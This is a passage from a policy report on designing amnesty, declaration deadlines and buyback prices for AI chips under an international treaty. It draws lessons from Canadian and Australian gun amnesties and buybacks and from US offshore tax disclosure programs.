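Two other features of the Canadian amnesty would be mistakes in a chip law. Owners who declared nothing had the same protection from prosecution as those who declared everything, and each extension benefited both groups. A chip law should give amnesty only to owners who declare, and any extension should cover only those who have already declared.

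The other feature is a reminder sent after the amnesty ends. Canadian officials plan to write to licensed owners who still have their registered guns, and to give their names to the police only if they do nothing. An owner who knows this can ignore the deadline and wait for the letter. Officials with a list of likely chip owners should send their reminders while the window is still open, as New Zealand's police did by telephone.

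A treaty would make the deadline more believable than Canada's, which the cabinet can extend with an order that takes effect the same day. A government that extended its chip declaration window this way would submit its register late and break the treaty unless its partners had consented first. The treaty could still allow for accidents, for example by adding a day to the window for each day the declaration website is down.

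### The case for a short window and for a long one

A short window gives owners less time to hide or sell their chips. With two extra months, the university in the earlier example could perhaps move its servers to a building rented in another name. If that cut its estimated chance of discovery from 20 to 10 percent, it would do better to hide the servers than to declare them. A freeze on chip sales during the window would make selling harder, but owners could still move their machines.

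A long window is also riskier for chips than for rifles. During Canada's amnesty, owners could not legally shoot their banned rifles, and a rifle in a locked cabinet does no more harm in the fifth year than in the first. An undeclared cluster can keep training models until the window closes, and new deliveries add to the stock of chips every week.

The main argument for a long window is that small owners find out late. A university has to learn that the treaty exists, count its departments' servers and decide who will sign the form. Someone holding smuggled chips has to find a lawyer they trust and ask whether immunity covers their employees and lender. Canadian gun owners had heard about their country's ban for years, yet more than half of the guns they declared were reported after the first week and before the final rush, and owners facing a new rule would probably take longer.

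Owners need less time to count their chips than to learn the rule and decide whether to declare. A cluster of 100 H100s fills about a dozen servers, and one technician could probably list the serial numbers in a day. Owners could do much of the learning and deciding before the window opens if the government published the threshold, the form and the immunity terms when it signed the treaty, which may be months before the treaty takes effect. Early publication would also warn people who intend to hide their chips, but the negotiations will already have warned them.

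Splitting the declaration into two steps would save more time. Canada let owners finish after the deadline if they had opened a case before it, and it made an exception for soldiers and police officers posted abroad. Together these rules seem to have added about 1,150 guns. A chip law could first require a short notice with the address and the approximate number of chips, then allow a few more weeks for the full list of serial numbers. The notice would secure the owner's immunity as long as the full list followed. It would also make selling chips in the meantime harder, because inspectors would know about how many to expect at that address.

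### One deadline or several

A single deadline is easier to advertise and makes it clear to every owner which date applies. Appendix D of MIRI's draft agreement instead gives an example schedule based on size, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and a further 30 days for those above 10,000. The reason to hurry large owners is that their clusters would reach the prohibited level of training sooner, at the rate of use assumed in the draft.

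| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the prohibited level | Deadline in the draft's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 40 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Later |
| 100 | 4 months | Later |
| 16 | 2 years | Later |

No practical deadline is short enough to stop owners of the largest clusters from finishing a prohibited run before they declare. Governments would have to rely on satellite images, power data and inspectors at the known sites from the first day. For these owners, an early deadline mainly gives inspectors an inventory to check. It also registers most of the world's computing capacity within weeks, because a few American companies own most of it.

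The second limit looks too high. An owner of 5,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in a little over two days, yet would have as much time to declare them as a small laboratory. Such an owner probably runs a professional data center that keeps a list of its machines, so 40 days should be enough. Lowering the limit to 1,000 would also match the draft's rule that clusters below that size must move to shared facilities.

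Deadlines that depend on cluster size give owners a reason to make their clusters look smaller. A company with 1,200 chips could move 300 to another building and gain several weeks. The draft already bans splitting a cluster to avoid registration, and the law could extend that ban to splitting for a later deadline by counting each cluster's chips as of the day the government signs the treaty. An owner unsure which deadline applies could file the short notice by the earlier date and meet either one.

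Small owners will also watch what happens to the first companies that declare. If a newspaper prints one of their declarations, or prosecutors use it to charge the seller, a dealer with smuggled chips may decide that the immunity is worthless. If the government keeps its promises to them, he has some evidence that it will keep its promises to him. A single deadline would give him less evidence, although the rush in Canada's last four days suggests that many owners put off the decision anyway.

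A schedule along these lines would fit inside the draft's 120 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The government tests the form, publishes the immunity terms and collects sales records |
| 0 | The treaty takes effect, the window opens and officials contact every owner on their lists |
| 10 | Owners of clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents submit full lists |
| 40 | Owners of clusters above 1,000 submit full lists |
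| 60 | Officials telephone listed owners who have not replied |
| 75 | The window closes, and all remaining owners above the 16-H100 limit must have filed at least a short notice |
| 95 | Owners who filed a short notice submit full lists |
| 120 | The government submits the register to the inspectorate |

The 75-day window for small owners is about as long as Canada's window for individuals. Ending it at day 45 would leave more time for checking but, by a rough estimate from the Canadian figures, would lose about a quarter of the declarations. Extending it to day 100 would bring in some more owners but leave officials less than three weeks to read their declarations.

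Officials could not inspect every small cluster in the 25 days after the last lists arrive. By comparison, Canada began assessing its 67,000 guns in April and planned to keep collecting them until the autumn. The first register would therefore have to include unchecked entries, marked as such, which inspectors could confirm or correct in its regular updates. This would also resolve the mismatch between Article V and Appendix D, because small owners would declare within the 120 days and inspectors could take until the second year to visit them.

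## Setting the buyback price

Immunity protects owners from punishment but does not compensate them for their chips, so a government that wants some owners to give up their chips as well as list them must also decide what to pay. In 1996, Australia began buying about 640,000 guns at prices set by a single national list. The listed prices caused little trouble, but officials spent millions of dollars on weapons and parts that nobody had thought to list.

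### Australia's price list

On 28 April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Within two weeks, the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to compensate their owners. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), most states bought guns from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997. The federal government funded the purchases through a one-year increase in the Medicare levy, a charge on incomes that helps pay for public health care.

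| Item | Amount at the end of the scheme |
|---|---|
| Expected revenue from the levy | about A$500 million |
| Compensation to gun owners | A$304 million |
| States' costs of running the scheme | A$57 million |
| National publicity campaign | A$4 million |
| Dealers' lost business | 480 claims, not yet valued |

The compensation comes to about A$475 a gun. *International Traffic in Small Arms* (Mouzos 1999) gives a later total of A$378 million for 643,726 guns, or A$588 each. The increase probably includes dealers' claims, which officials had barely begun to process when the auditors reported.

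A working group that included a gun dealer and the government's valuation office compiled the price list from magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and advice from leading retailers. The list started with about 340 models. Independent valuers assessed guns worth more than A$2,500. Every state used the same list because governments feared that owners would otherwise take their guns to whichever state paid most. About two-thirds of the members of the main shooting association who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received.

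The list used values from March 1996, the month before the attack. A ban can make a gun worthless on the legal market, and news of a buyback can push its price up. The March values avoided both effects.

The budget was set less carefully. Before the scheme began, officials combined the states' estimates to get about 1.5 million banned guns. Buying all of them at A$475 each would have cost A$713 million, far more than the levy would raise. The prime minister promised the states that the federal government would cover two-thirds of any extra compensation, but owners handed in fewer than half the estimated number of guns. A government that budgets for fewer chips than it believes exist is in effect planning to collect only some of them.

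### What share of the banned guns Australia collected

In *Australia*, a chapter on the buyback and its effects, Reuter and Mouzos report estimates that owners surrendered 40 to 80 percent of the banned guns. The range is wide because researchers disagree about how many banned guns there were. A rate of 40 percent implies about 1.6 million, close to the officials' estimate, while 80 percent implies 800,000.

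The state figures come from different kinds of evidence. Victoria had 220,000 banned guns on its register and received about 210,000, but a fifth of those were unregistered. Owners therefore surrendered about 168,000 registered guns, or 76 percent of those on the register, though Reuter and Mouzos give the figure as about 70 percent. Farmers may have lawfully kept some of the rest, since they could keep certain types for their work. Tasmania's police estimated that owners there surrendered 90 percent. Gun Control Australia, a campaign group, put the figure for New South Wales and Queensland at perhaps 50 percent.

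A telephone survey in mid-1997 estimated that 650,000 people had owned a banned gun when the scheme began and that 27 percent of them still did. Most of the remaining owners said they would probably surrender their guns before the deadline. Reuter and Mouzos distrust such answers because few people admit to a stranger that they are breaking a widely discussed law.

The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, had better records. Its register listed 3,800 banned guns, and by the end the territory had accounted for all but 144 of them (96 percent). But people there surrendered 5,380 banned guns, so at least 1,580 of them, or 29 percent, had not been on the register. Some may have belonged to people from outside the territory. The territory could therefore report 96 percent compliance for registered guns without knowing how many unregistered ones people had kept.

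Payment was not the only reason people came forward. Anyone could hand in an unlicensed gun of a type that remained legal without penalty, though they received no payment for it. In New South Wales, people gave up 37,000 guns on those terms, alongside 155,000 banned ones.

### Weapons that were not on the list

The federal law that funded Australia's gun buyback covered only the newly banned types of weapon. Owners also brought in machine guns, grenade launchers, rocket launchers and other weapons that the states had banned years earlier, and several states asked the federal office coordinating the scheme whether to pay for them. In November 1996 the office told Tasmania and New South Wales in writing that the federal government would reimburse them. The office had not checked the law or consulted senior officials in its department. Six of the eight states and territories paid for such weapons.

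The auditors estimated that at least A$7.5 million was spent on weapons and parts outside the law's scope. Government lawyers later concluded that the federal advances to the states had been lawful, but that many of these weapons did not qualify for compensation. On 2 October 1997, two days after the scheme ended, the federal Parliament passed a law to cover the payments.

With no listed price, states chose their own. The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for 22 or 23 Second World War aircraft cannon (the audit report gives both numbers). Queensland paid about A$2,500 each for the same type. The territory had faxed the federal office about the cannon, but the office misplaced the fax.

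The guidelines also promised dealers the retail price for spare parts, which worked for small quantities. A Tasmanian dealer then surrendered five tonnes of machine-gun parts and claimed about A$2 million, which the state paid. Officials responded by limiting compensation to "commercial quantities" and paying scrap value for the rest.

The auditors thought a formal risk assessment might have caught these problems early. They pointed out that the government could have extended the amnesty to already-banned weapons without paying for them, which is what South Australia and Western Australia did.

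A chip buyback would attract items that are not on the price list, such as prototype processors, boxes of spare circuit boards and chips from little-known small designers, and the law needs a rule for them. Officials could accept and record such an item on the day it arrives, give the owner a receipt, and pay only after valuers have set one price for every office. The Australian Capital Territory did something similar in 1996, when it took in about 1,000 newly banned guns before the national price list came out in August, then processed them in September.

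Some owners appear to have spent their compensation on more guns. Mouzos found that imports of rifles and shotguns rose from about 33,000 in the year to June 1996 to 83,000 the following year, then fell to 23,000. The evidence for the motive is anecdotal, but if the whole increase came from people replacing surrendered guns, they replaced about 8 percent of the guns collected. Those owners were buying types that remained legal. A company that sells its old chips to the state could likewise spend the money on newer ones, and a treaty would gain little unless those also had to be declared.

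### New South Wales and its second phase

Australia is now running another buyback. After two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in December 2025, New South Wales limited most licensed owners to four or ten guns, depending on their reason for having them, and reclassified some types of gun. Its buyback opened on 2 November 2026. The Australian Prime Minister's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* estimates that the new rules affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 license holders.

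The state pays one fixed price for each broad type of gun. Owners and dealers in Western Australia surrendered 83,764 guns between February 2024 and January 2026, according to the WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*. Western Australia paid less for older guns. The WA Government's *Voluntary Buyback Scheme* lists its prices for the fifth round.

| Type of gun | New South Wales | Western Australia, first licensed less than 6 years ago | Western Australia, first licensed more than 6 years ago |
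|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$560 |
| Semi-automatic handgun | A$850 | A$833 | A$466 |
| Double-barrel shotgun | A$850 | A$750 | A$420 |
| Single-barrel shotgun | A$650 | A$625 | A$350 |
| Rimfire rifle | A$600 | A$416 | A$233 |
| Centrefire rifle | A$1,000 | A$938 | A$525 |
| Air rifle | A$450 | A$416 | A$233 |

Fixed prices are quick to apply, but they are too high for cheap guns and too low for good ones. Field & Game Australia, a shooters' association, warns its members that the New South Wales payments may not reflect market value. In Spina-Matthews's *NSW gun buyback could leave gun owners thousands out of pocket*, a state politician reports the same worry among farmers.

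In response, the government plans a second phase from early 2027, when owners of guns worth A$3,000 or more will be able to pay a fee for a valuation and then receive up to A$10,000. In *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW*, the NSW Government asks owners who want a valuation not to surrender the gun through the standard route, and so to wait. Someone with a rifle worth A$4,000 would get A$1,000 today and perhaps A$4,000, less the fee, in a few months.

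It is harder to tell whether the second phase also delays owners of ordinary guns. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender another 8,946. Together these are 4 percent of the guns affected. The low share is weak evidence of delay, because only six police stations were accepting guns, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). Another 34 stations were due to start on 1 December, and the Grenfell Record's *Gun buyback program set for Grenfell in 2027* gives 8 February 2027 as the start of the last stage. Owners were also under no legal pressure, since the limits and reclassifications were not yet in force.

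Later figures could be more useful if the state published surrenders by month and type of gun. If owners handed in air rifles promptly but held back centrefire rifles until the second phase, they might be waiting for more money. They might also be giving up the guns they value least, as an owner who has to cut 14 guns to ten usually will, whatever the government has promised for next year. A clearer test would compare owners of reclassified guns worth just under A$3,000 with owners of reclassified guns worth just over it, since neither group can choose which guns to surrender.

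Two other early signs are weak. *Firearm reform in focus as buybacks announced*, an article in the local newspaper Young Witness, cites a shooters' group as saying that dealers had seen fewer guns come in through the older, unpaid amnesty. Owners would hold back guns if they expected to be paid for them later, but the group opposes the reforms and its evidence is anecdotal. It also expects some owners to register surplus guns to relatives who have licenses. A company with chips could similarly transfer a few servers to a sister firm so that each firm stays under the threshold.

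### Expecting a better offer

An owner will wait for a higher buyback price if the expected increase is larger than the cost of waiting, and the money the chips earn in the meantime lowers that cost.

Suppose the state offers $20,000 a chip and an owner believes there is a 30 percent chance that it will raise the offer to $25,000 in three months. The expected gain from waiting is $1,500 a chip, or $150,000 for an owner of 100 chips, and the owner can also use the chips for those three months. A minister's vague remark that the offer is under review could create that belief.

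Governments can remove this reason to wait by promising in law to pay earlier sellers the difference if the price rises. The promise would also make an increase less likely. If the state had already bought 50,000 chips, raising the price by $5,000 per chip would cost it $250 million in payments to earlier sellers. A government that expects to improve its offer should therefore take the chips first and settle the price later. New South Wales could have accepted valuable rifles immediately and topped up the payments in 2027, although owners would have had to trust a valuation made after they handed over their guns.

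### What a chip is worth

**The starting value** could follow the Australian method of using market prices from just before the policy became public. MIRI estimates that an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Secondhand prices would be lower, and officials would have to collect them from resellers, auctioneers and lenders. The examples here use $20,000, as did the earlier calculations for a university with 100 chips.

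Chips lose value much faster than guns because each new generation does more computing for the same money and electricity. Australia's gun buyback could use March 1996 prices for a year without much harm. Suppose a chip's market price starts at $20,000 and falls by 3 percent a month. After six months the chip is worth about $16,700. If the government still pays $20,000, a dealer can buy chips on the open market and sell them to the government at a profit of more than $3,000 each.

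Western Australia's schedule cuts the payment once, by 44 percent, at six years. A schedule for chips would need a separate price for each model, reduced every month or quarter.

A treaty that restricted the supply of new chips could instead raise the price of old ones, particularly those no inspector knew about. In the earlier example, hiding 100 chips was worth $1.7 million to the university. If scarcity raises the value of the hidden chips from $2.5 million to $3.75 million, hiding them becomes worth $2.7 million, and the state would have to offer $27,000 a chip instead of $20,000. But the treaty would also ban the largest training runs, so some companies would have more chips than they could lawfully use, and prices might fall. Drafters cannot know which effect will be stronger. Promising to pay earlier sellers the difference if the price later rises would let drafters start low without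 penalizing people who sold early.

Countries should use the same price list, as the Australian states did. If China paid $30,000 for a chip and the United States paid $20,000, an American owner would have a reason to smuggle chips to China and sell them to the government there. A country could also refuse to pay for any chip that entered after the price became public, but it would need import records good enough to tell when each chip arrived.

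Servers raise the same problem as the Tasmanian machine-gun parts. A server contains processors, memory, power supplies and network cards as well as AI chips, and an owner who sells only the AI chips keeps an expensive machine that he could fit with AI chips again. The state should therefore offer a price for the complete server. It could pay less for loose chips unless the owner shows that he never had the server. To guard against replicas, officials should run each machine before paying for it.

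Broken chips need a lower price, as MIRI's Appendix D proposes, and officials should witness their destruction. Otherwise owners could sell them for repair, as happened with guns in Queensland. The state at first let owners remove "inoperable" guns from its register, according to Reuter and Mouzos, and two dealers sold a substantial number of them. People in other states then reassembled these into unregistered working guns.

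**Lost business** is harder to value than equipment. Australia paid gun dealers the published retail price for the stock they held, which took the guns off sale quickly. But its rules on compensating them for future lost income were vague, and ministers did not agree on a formula until July 1997, ten weeks before the scheme closed. Officials had not estimated what these claims would cost. Reuter and Mouzos put total payments to dealers at A$50 million. New South Wales has chosen the simpler approach of granting each eligible dealer up to A$25,000.

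In a chip buyback, small cloud companies that rent out computing time have the most to lose. A fixed grant would be far too small for some of them, and an open promise to cover lost profits would invite years of argument about what those profits would have been. Moving the chips to a monitored site and letting the company keep renting them out would avoid most of the loss. The state would then owe compensation mainly for the days the chips were off. If 100 chips earn $30 a day each and the move takes ten days, compensation for those days would be $30,000.

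Owners who sell their chips could also choose computing time at a monitored facility instead of cash. This would suit a university with research to finish, and it would prevent sellers from using the money to buy replacements, as seems to have happened after the Australian gun buyback.

**A cut-off date** could work as it does for immunity, with the state paying the scheduled price only for chips the owner had before the first public announcement. For chips he bought lawfully afterwards, it could pay the scheduled price or his purchase price, whichever is lower, and he would still have to declare them. Rumors can start a rush even before an announcement. The Point (2026), an Australian outlet that favors the new gun limits, shows a spike in applications to buy guns in New South Wales in December 2025, the month of the attack and of the new law. Some applicants may have wanted to buy before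 the limits took effect, but nothing shows how many, or that any expected compensation.

### A falling price schedule

A buyback price that falls during the window can make it more profitable for owners to surrender chips early. Suppose each chip earns its owner $30 a day after electricity and other costs, and the window lasts 75 days. One government offers a flat $20,000 a chip. Another offers $21,000 on the first day and lowers the price by $40 each day.

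| Day of surrender | Flat price | Flat price plus earnings so far | Falling price | Falling price plus earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| 25 | $20,000 | $20,750 | $20,000 | $20,750 |
| 50 | $20,000 | $21,500 | $19,000 | $20,500 |
| 75 | $20,000 | $22,250 | $18,000 | $20,250 |

An owner of 100 chips who waits until the last day gains $225,000 under the flat price but loses $75,000 under the falling price. The price has to fall each day by more than the chip earns, so a state that underestimates rental income could set the reduction too low to have any effect.

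The final price also has to stay above what hiding a chip is worth to its owner. For the university, hiding was worth $17,000 a chip, so even the last day's $18,000 is enough. For the front company in the earlier example, which has no assets to pay a fine, hiding was worth $19,000, so it would accept the offer only until about day 50. A steep schedule could therefore lose the owners who are hardest to reach.

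A buyback price that falls over time also penalizes owners who hear about the rule late, and most of them will be small. A university that needed all 75 days to find its servers and get a signature would receive $300,000 less than one that sold on the first day.

Both problems shrink if the price depends on the day the owner files the short notice listing his chips, and officials set the collection date. The owner then keeps earning until collection whether he files early or late, so delay brings him little extra income. A reduction of $10 a day might be enough. The price would fall from $21,000 to $20,250 over the window, and the slow university would lose $75,000 instead of $300,000. The front company would still do better by accepting the last day's offer than by hiding its chips.

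This version is somewhat slower, since chips stay in use until officials collect them. But inspectors would know where the chips were and could collect the largest clusters first.

### Paying for smuggled chips

Paying for smuggled chips is harder to defend than forgiving the smuggler, because the state would be buying contraband with public money. Under Australia's 2026 scheme, owners of illegal guns can hand them in under a permanent amnesty but will receive no payment, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme*. New Zealand treated unlicensed owners in much the same way.

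Australia's 1996 gun buyback does not show whether payment brings in more illegal items. Six states and territories paid for already-banned weapons and two did not, but the federal government did not require states to count surrendered weapons by category, so the two groups cannot be compared. Victoria, which paid for machine guns, received 247 among more than 207,000 guns. Either Victorians owned very few machine guns, or payment did not persuade most owners to surrender them.

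Reuter and Mouzos also point out that a buyback makes buying a gun less risky, because the buyer is guaranteed at least the state's price for it later. It can also give thieves a safe, quick way to sell stolen guns. A smuggler who expects the state to pay $20,000 for any chip he declares has a similar guarantee.

The price for smuggled chips should therefore be well below what it costs to smuggle one, so that nobody smuggles chips to sell them to the state. A low price can still attract some owners, because immunity is worth a lot to them. In the earlier example, hiding was worth only $0.7 million to a smuggler who had 100 chips, was offered full immunity and faced a 20 percent chance of discovery, so he would accept any price above $7,000 a chip.

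Lowering the buyback price, like charging an amnesty fee, leads some smugglers not to declare their chips because they expect to get away with it. At $12,000 a chip, a smuggler declares only if he thinks the chance of discovery is at least 14 percent, compared with about 5 percent at $20,000.

Paying the full price for every smuggled chip would be expensive. At $20,000 each, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate for China would cost about $13 billion. A cheaper arrangement is to let a smuggler either keep his chips at a monitored site without payment or sell them at a reduced price. The chips would still be counted under the treaty, and a lawful owner who sells would get more money than a smuggler who sells.

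A buyer who did not know his chips were smuggled has a better claim to the full price. To prove this, he could show an invoice from an established dealer at a normal market price. Someone who paid cash for unmarked boxes would have more difficulty.

### Paying for a declaration

Under the treaty, the state needs a list of chips before it needs the chips, and paying owners only for surrender is an inefficient way to get that list. Owners who want to keep their chips get no money for declaring them, as Canadian gun owners who hoped to keep their rifles found. The state can offer a small payment for an accurate declaration and a separate price to anyone who then chooses to sell.

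People will often register things without payment if they are allowed to keep them. In a four-month amnesty in New South Wales in 2001, people registered 72,000 guns and handed in only 5,772, and the state paid for neither (Reuter and Mouzos). Declaring chips is a greater burden because a small owner also has to move his machines, so some payment may help.

The buyback price should be a flat sum for each site, because a payment for each chip would reward owners who declare chips they do not have. New South Wales now handles ammunition this way, paying a single A$150 to each license holder who brings in at least a kilogram along with an eligible gun. The government could pay the chip owner after an inspector has visited the site and found the declared chips there.

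If a country has 1,000 small owners with 100 chips each, paying each owner $10,000 to declare costs $10 million, while buying all their chips at $20,000 each costs $2 billion. The $10,000 would cover a technician's time and some legal advice, which might be enough for a university that has been putting off the paperwork. It would not persuade the university that estimates its chance of discovery at 10 percent, because hiding is worth $50,000 more to it than declaring. A $50,000 payment would, but paying that to all 1,000 owners would cost $50 million, and much of the money would go to owners who would have declared anyway.

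## Reopening the window on worse terms

Some owners will still be hiding chips when the window closes, whatever the terms. The legislature can then keep it shut, as American officials have largely done with machine guns since 1968, or reopen it on worse terms. The US Internal Revenue Service reopened its offer to owners of hidden foreign bank accounts three times and raised the penalty each time. More people came forward in 2011 than in 2009 despite the higher penalty, probably because the government had by then shown that it could get customers' names from Swiss banks.

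### Four programs at rising prices

The United States taxes its citizens and residents on their worldwide income. Those with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must also file a yearly report listing them. Deliberately failing to file that report can cost half the account's balance, and hiding the income can lead to prison. But until about 2008 the IRS had little chance of finding an account in a country with strict banking secrecy.

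To join the 2009 program, a taxpayer had to apply before the IRS began investigating him, show that the money came from a legal source and disclose all his hidden accounts. He then corrected six years of tax returns and paid the missing tax with interest, plus a penalty of about 20 percent of that tax. He also paid an "offshore penalty", normally 20 percent of the highest combined balance of his accounts in those years. In return, he avoided prosecution. The table draws on *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

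| Program opened | Program closed | Years of back tax | Standard offshore penalty | People who came forward | Collected by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | April 2003 | 4 | none | 1,321 | $200 million |
| March 2009 | October 2009 | 6 | 20% | 15,000 | $4.1 billion |
| February 2011 | September 2011 | 8 | 25% | 18,000 | $1.4 billion |
| January 2012 | September 2018 | 8 | 27.5% | about 23,000 | not available |

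The number of participants in the last program comes from subtracting the earlier programs' participants from the total in IRS (2018), which reports 56,000 participants and $11.1 billion since 2009. The IRS announced those totals six months before the last program closed.

The 2003 program was the cheapest to join and attracted the fewest people. Its shorter window, three months compared with about seven for each of the next two programs, can't explain a tenfold difference in participation. In 2003 the IRS was mainly tracing people through credit cards issued by offshore banks. By 2009 it was getting names from one of the largest banks in Switzerland.

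The offshore penalty was often much larger than the tax. In the 2009 cases that the IRS had closed by November 2012, the median participant owed about $12,700 in tax for the six years and paid an offshore penalty of about $108,000. A quarter of participants owed less than $1,700 in tax. Tax lawyers called the penalty "rough justice" because many of the accounts had grown untaxed for decades and the IRS could not practically collect the tax for all those years.

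The IRS later lowered the penalty for less serious cases. It charged 5 percent on accounts the owner had neither opened nor used, such as many inherited ones, and from 2011 it charged 12.5 percent on accounts worth less than $75,000. People who had joined in 2009 could claim the new rates retroactively, so they lost nothing by coming forward early. The terms got harsher for others, and by 2018 the 27.5 percent penalty could reach 50 percent in some cases, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *IRS Announces the End of Its Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program* (2018).

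### How Swiss bank customers learned they might be found

In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, who had worked for the Swiss bank UBS, told the American government that the bank was helping customers hide money from the IRS. In 2008 a federal court let the IRS serve UBS with a "John Doe summons", which demands information about people the government cannot yet name. In February 2009 UBS admitted its part in the scheme and agreed to pay $780 million.

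The government then went to court for details of about 52,000 accounts. Swiss law forbade the bank to hand them over, and in August 2009 the two governments settled on about 4,450. GAO reports that everyone involved agreed to keep the selection criteria secret until the disclosure program had closed. Meanwhile, UBS wrote to all its American account holders, stressing the penalties for failing to disclose before the Swiss released the names.

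If the names had been drawn at random, each account would have had about a 9 percent chance of selection, slightly below the 11 percent at which the university in the earlier example would declare its chips. But a customer with several million dollars in his account could reasonably guess that the IRS wanted his name more than most others, and because the criteria were secret, no one could rule himself out.

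IRS officials told GAO that publicity about these summonses did more than anything else to bring people into the programs. Among 2009 participants who reported their foreign accounts for 2008, 42 percent listed one in Switzerland, compared with 7 percent of everyone who reported foreign accounts. This fits the officials' view, although people with Swiss accounts were also more likely to have something to hide.

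The disclosures then helped the IRS find more people. Participants named the banks and advisers who had helped them, and the IRS surveyed them for more detail. Officials used the answers to pursue banks in Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Israel and India. In April 2011, while the next program was open, the IRS served a summons for the names of Americans with accounts at HSBC in India. Later applicants had to supply more information than those in 2009, including a separate statement for each foreign bank if their accounts totaled $1 million or more.

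Congress also passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act in 2010, which pressed foreign banks to report their American customers to the IRS from 2015. The IRS closed its offshore disclosure program in 2018, citing better reporting as one reason. The number of people coming forward had fallen from 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017. Most people the IRS could frighten into disclosing had probably already done so, and the rest may have hidden their money well enough to ignore the new law. The annual totals are not enough to tell which explanation matters more.

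### People who corrected their returns without joining

Many people began reporting their offshore accounts without joining a program. They avoided the offshore penalty but gave up the protection from prosecution. Some filed corrected returns for past years, which the IRS calls a quiet disclosure. Others began listing an old account on the current year's return as if they had just opened it.

GAO searched for quiet disclosures by looking for people who had filed late or corrected versions of both a tax return and an account report for 2003 to 2008. It found 10,595, excluding those who had joined the 2009 program. The IRS had found only several hundred cases using several methods of its own. Its most successful effort was accidental, when staff were rerouting returns that participants had sent to the wrong address. The IRS accepted GAO's method as reasonable, though only an audit could show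 how many of the 10,595 were hiding income.

*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) found an even larger group in IRS tax records. It counted US residents who filed an account report for the first time in at least three years, plus the program's participants. There were about 40,000 such people a year from 2005 to 2008 and about 90,000 in 2009. If 2009 would otherwise have looked like 2008, the government's campaign led about 50,000 people to reveal accounts worth about $100 billion. Only about 15,000 of them used the program.

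Several findings suggest that many of the other 35,000 had been evading tax, though some may have been paying their taxes all along and learned about the account report only from the publicity. The number of first-time filers with an account in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to about 4,500 in a year, while the number of new filers living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to use a foreign bank, hardly changed. The new filers' reported investment income also rose by about 63 percent compared with that of people who had reported their accounts every year, and very little of the increase came from American banks. Among program participants, the rise was about 112 percent.

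The two counts differ because GAO counted only people who corrected earlier years. Johannesen and colleagues found that most of the people they studied did not, since the number amending earlier account reports rose by only about 6,000 in 2009. Most of the 35,000 therefore paid nothing for those earlier years.

The choice between the two routes seems to have depended on the risk of being caught. About 45 percent of program participants had a Swiss account, compared with under 10 percent of people who reported on their own because of the campaign. For the Cayman Islands, where the IRS had no case like the one against UBS, the proportions were close to zero and 10 percent respectively. Participants also had larger accounts.

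The quiet route was risky for people the IRS found. GAO describes a man who used an HSBC account in Bermuda to avoid $40,624 in tax. After the news about UBS, he filed corrected returns and account reports for all six years. The government prosecuted him anyway, and he agreed to pay $76,283, half of the account's highest balance. Under the program, he would have paid about $30,500 and avoided prosecution.

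Quiet disclosure is less of a problem for a chip treaty than it was for the IRS. The IRS lost money when someone slipped an old account onto a new return, but an inspectorate that learns about a cluster has the information it wanted. Even so, a false purchase date would hide what the chips had been used for, and owners who could declare late without penalty would have no reason to meet the deadline. Officials could check when the chips were made in any supposedly new cluster that appears on the register after the window closes. Older chips may have been honestly bought secondhand, so officials should ask about them rather than impose a penalty.

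### Whether later windows teach people to wait

About 41,000 of the 56,000 participants came forward after the 2009 program closed, which gives some support to opening several windows. If the IRS had never reopened the window, many of them might have stayed hidden or used the quiet route. But some might have come forward in 2009 if they had been sure there would be no other chance.

The increase in the penalty was probably too small to stop people from waiting. On a $500,000 account, it rose from $100,000 in 2009 to $125,000 in 2011. That makes waiting look foolish for someone who was certain to confess eventually, but most people had no such plan and could wait to see whether the government went after their bank, then confess only if it did.

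Suppose an account holder in 2009 thought there was an even chance that the IRS would pursue his bank, and believed he was safe if it did not. Waiting would cost him an average of 12.5 percent of his account, since he would pay 25 percent if the IRS pursued the bank and nothing otherwise. Confessing at once would cost 20 percent, so he would wait. The later penalty would have to be above 40 percent to change his mind.

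The IRS may also learn his name before he applies, which would disqualify him. GAO notes that penalties outside a program could exceed the value of the account. If one in five people at a targeted bank lost their whole account that way, waiting would cost 20 percent on average, the same as confessing. A modest chance of being too late therefore has as much effect as raising the later penalty from 25 to 40 percent.

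*Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, by the economist Dominika Langenmayr, provides direct evidence that disclosure programs encourage evasion. As Johannesen and colleagues summarize it, Americans' deposits in offshore banking centers rose in 2009 compared with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to track American deposits before the program. Langenmayr interprets the rise as more evasion. Both studies could be right, because some people may have revealed old accounts while others, reassured that they could confess later, put new money abroad. But the financial crisis was also under way in 2009, and a comparison with other countries cannot remove the effects of shocks that hit only Americans.

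Her result concerns the existence of a program and is little evidence about the effects of repeating one. The same is true of most of the evidence against amnesties. In the laboratory experiment described earlier, students became less honest even after an amnesty they were told would be the only one, so promising never to repeat an amnesty may not prevent the damage.

Johannesen and colleagues cannot separate the program's effect from that of the UBS case and new treaties with tax havens, because all three arrived within about a year. Their figure of 50,000 therefore reflects the combined effect. That effect was also modest, since the $100 billion was about a tenth of what they cite as the offshore wealth of American households. A treaty inspectorate would consider a declaration program a failure if it revealed only a tenth of the hidden chips.

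### The American practice since 2018

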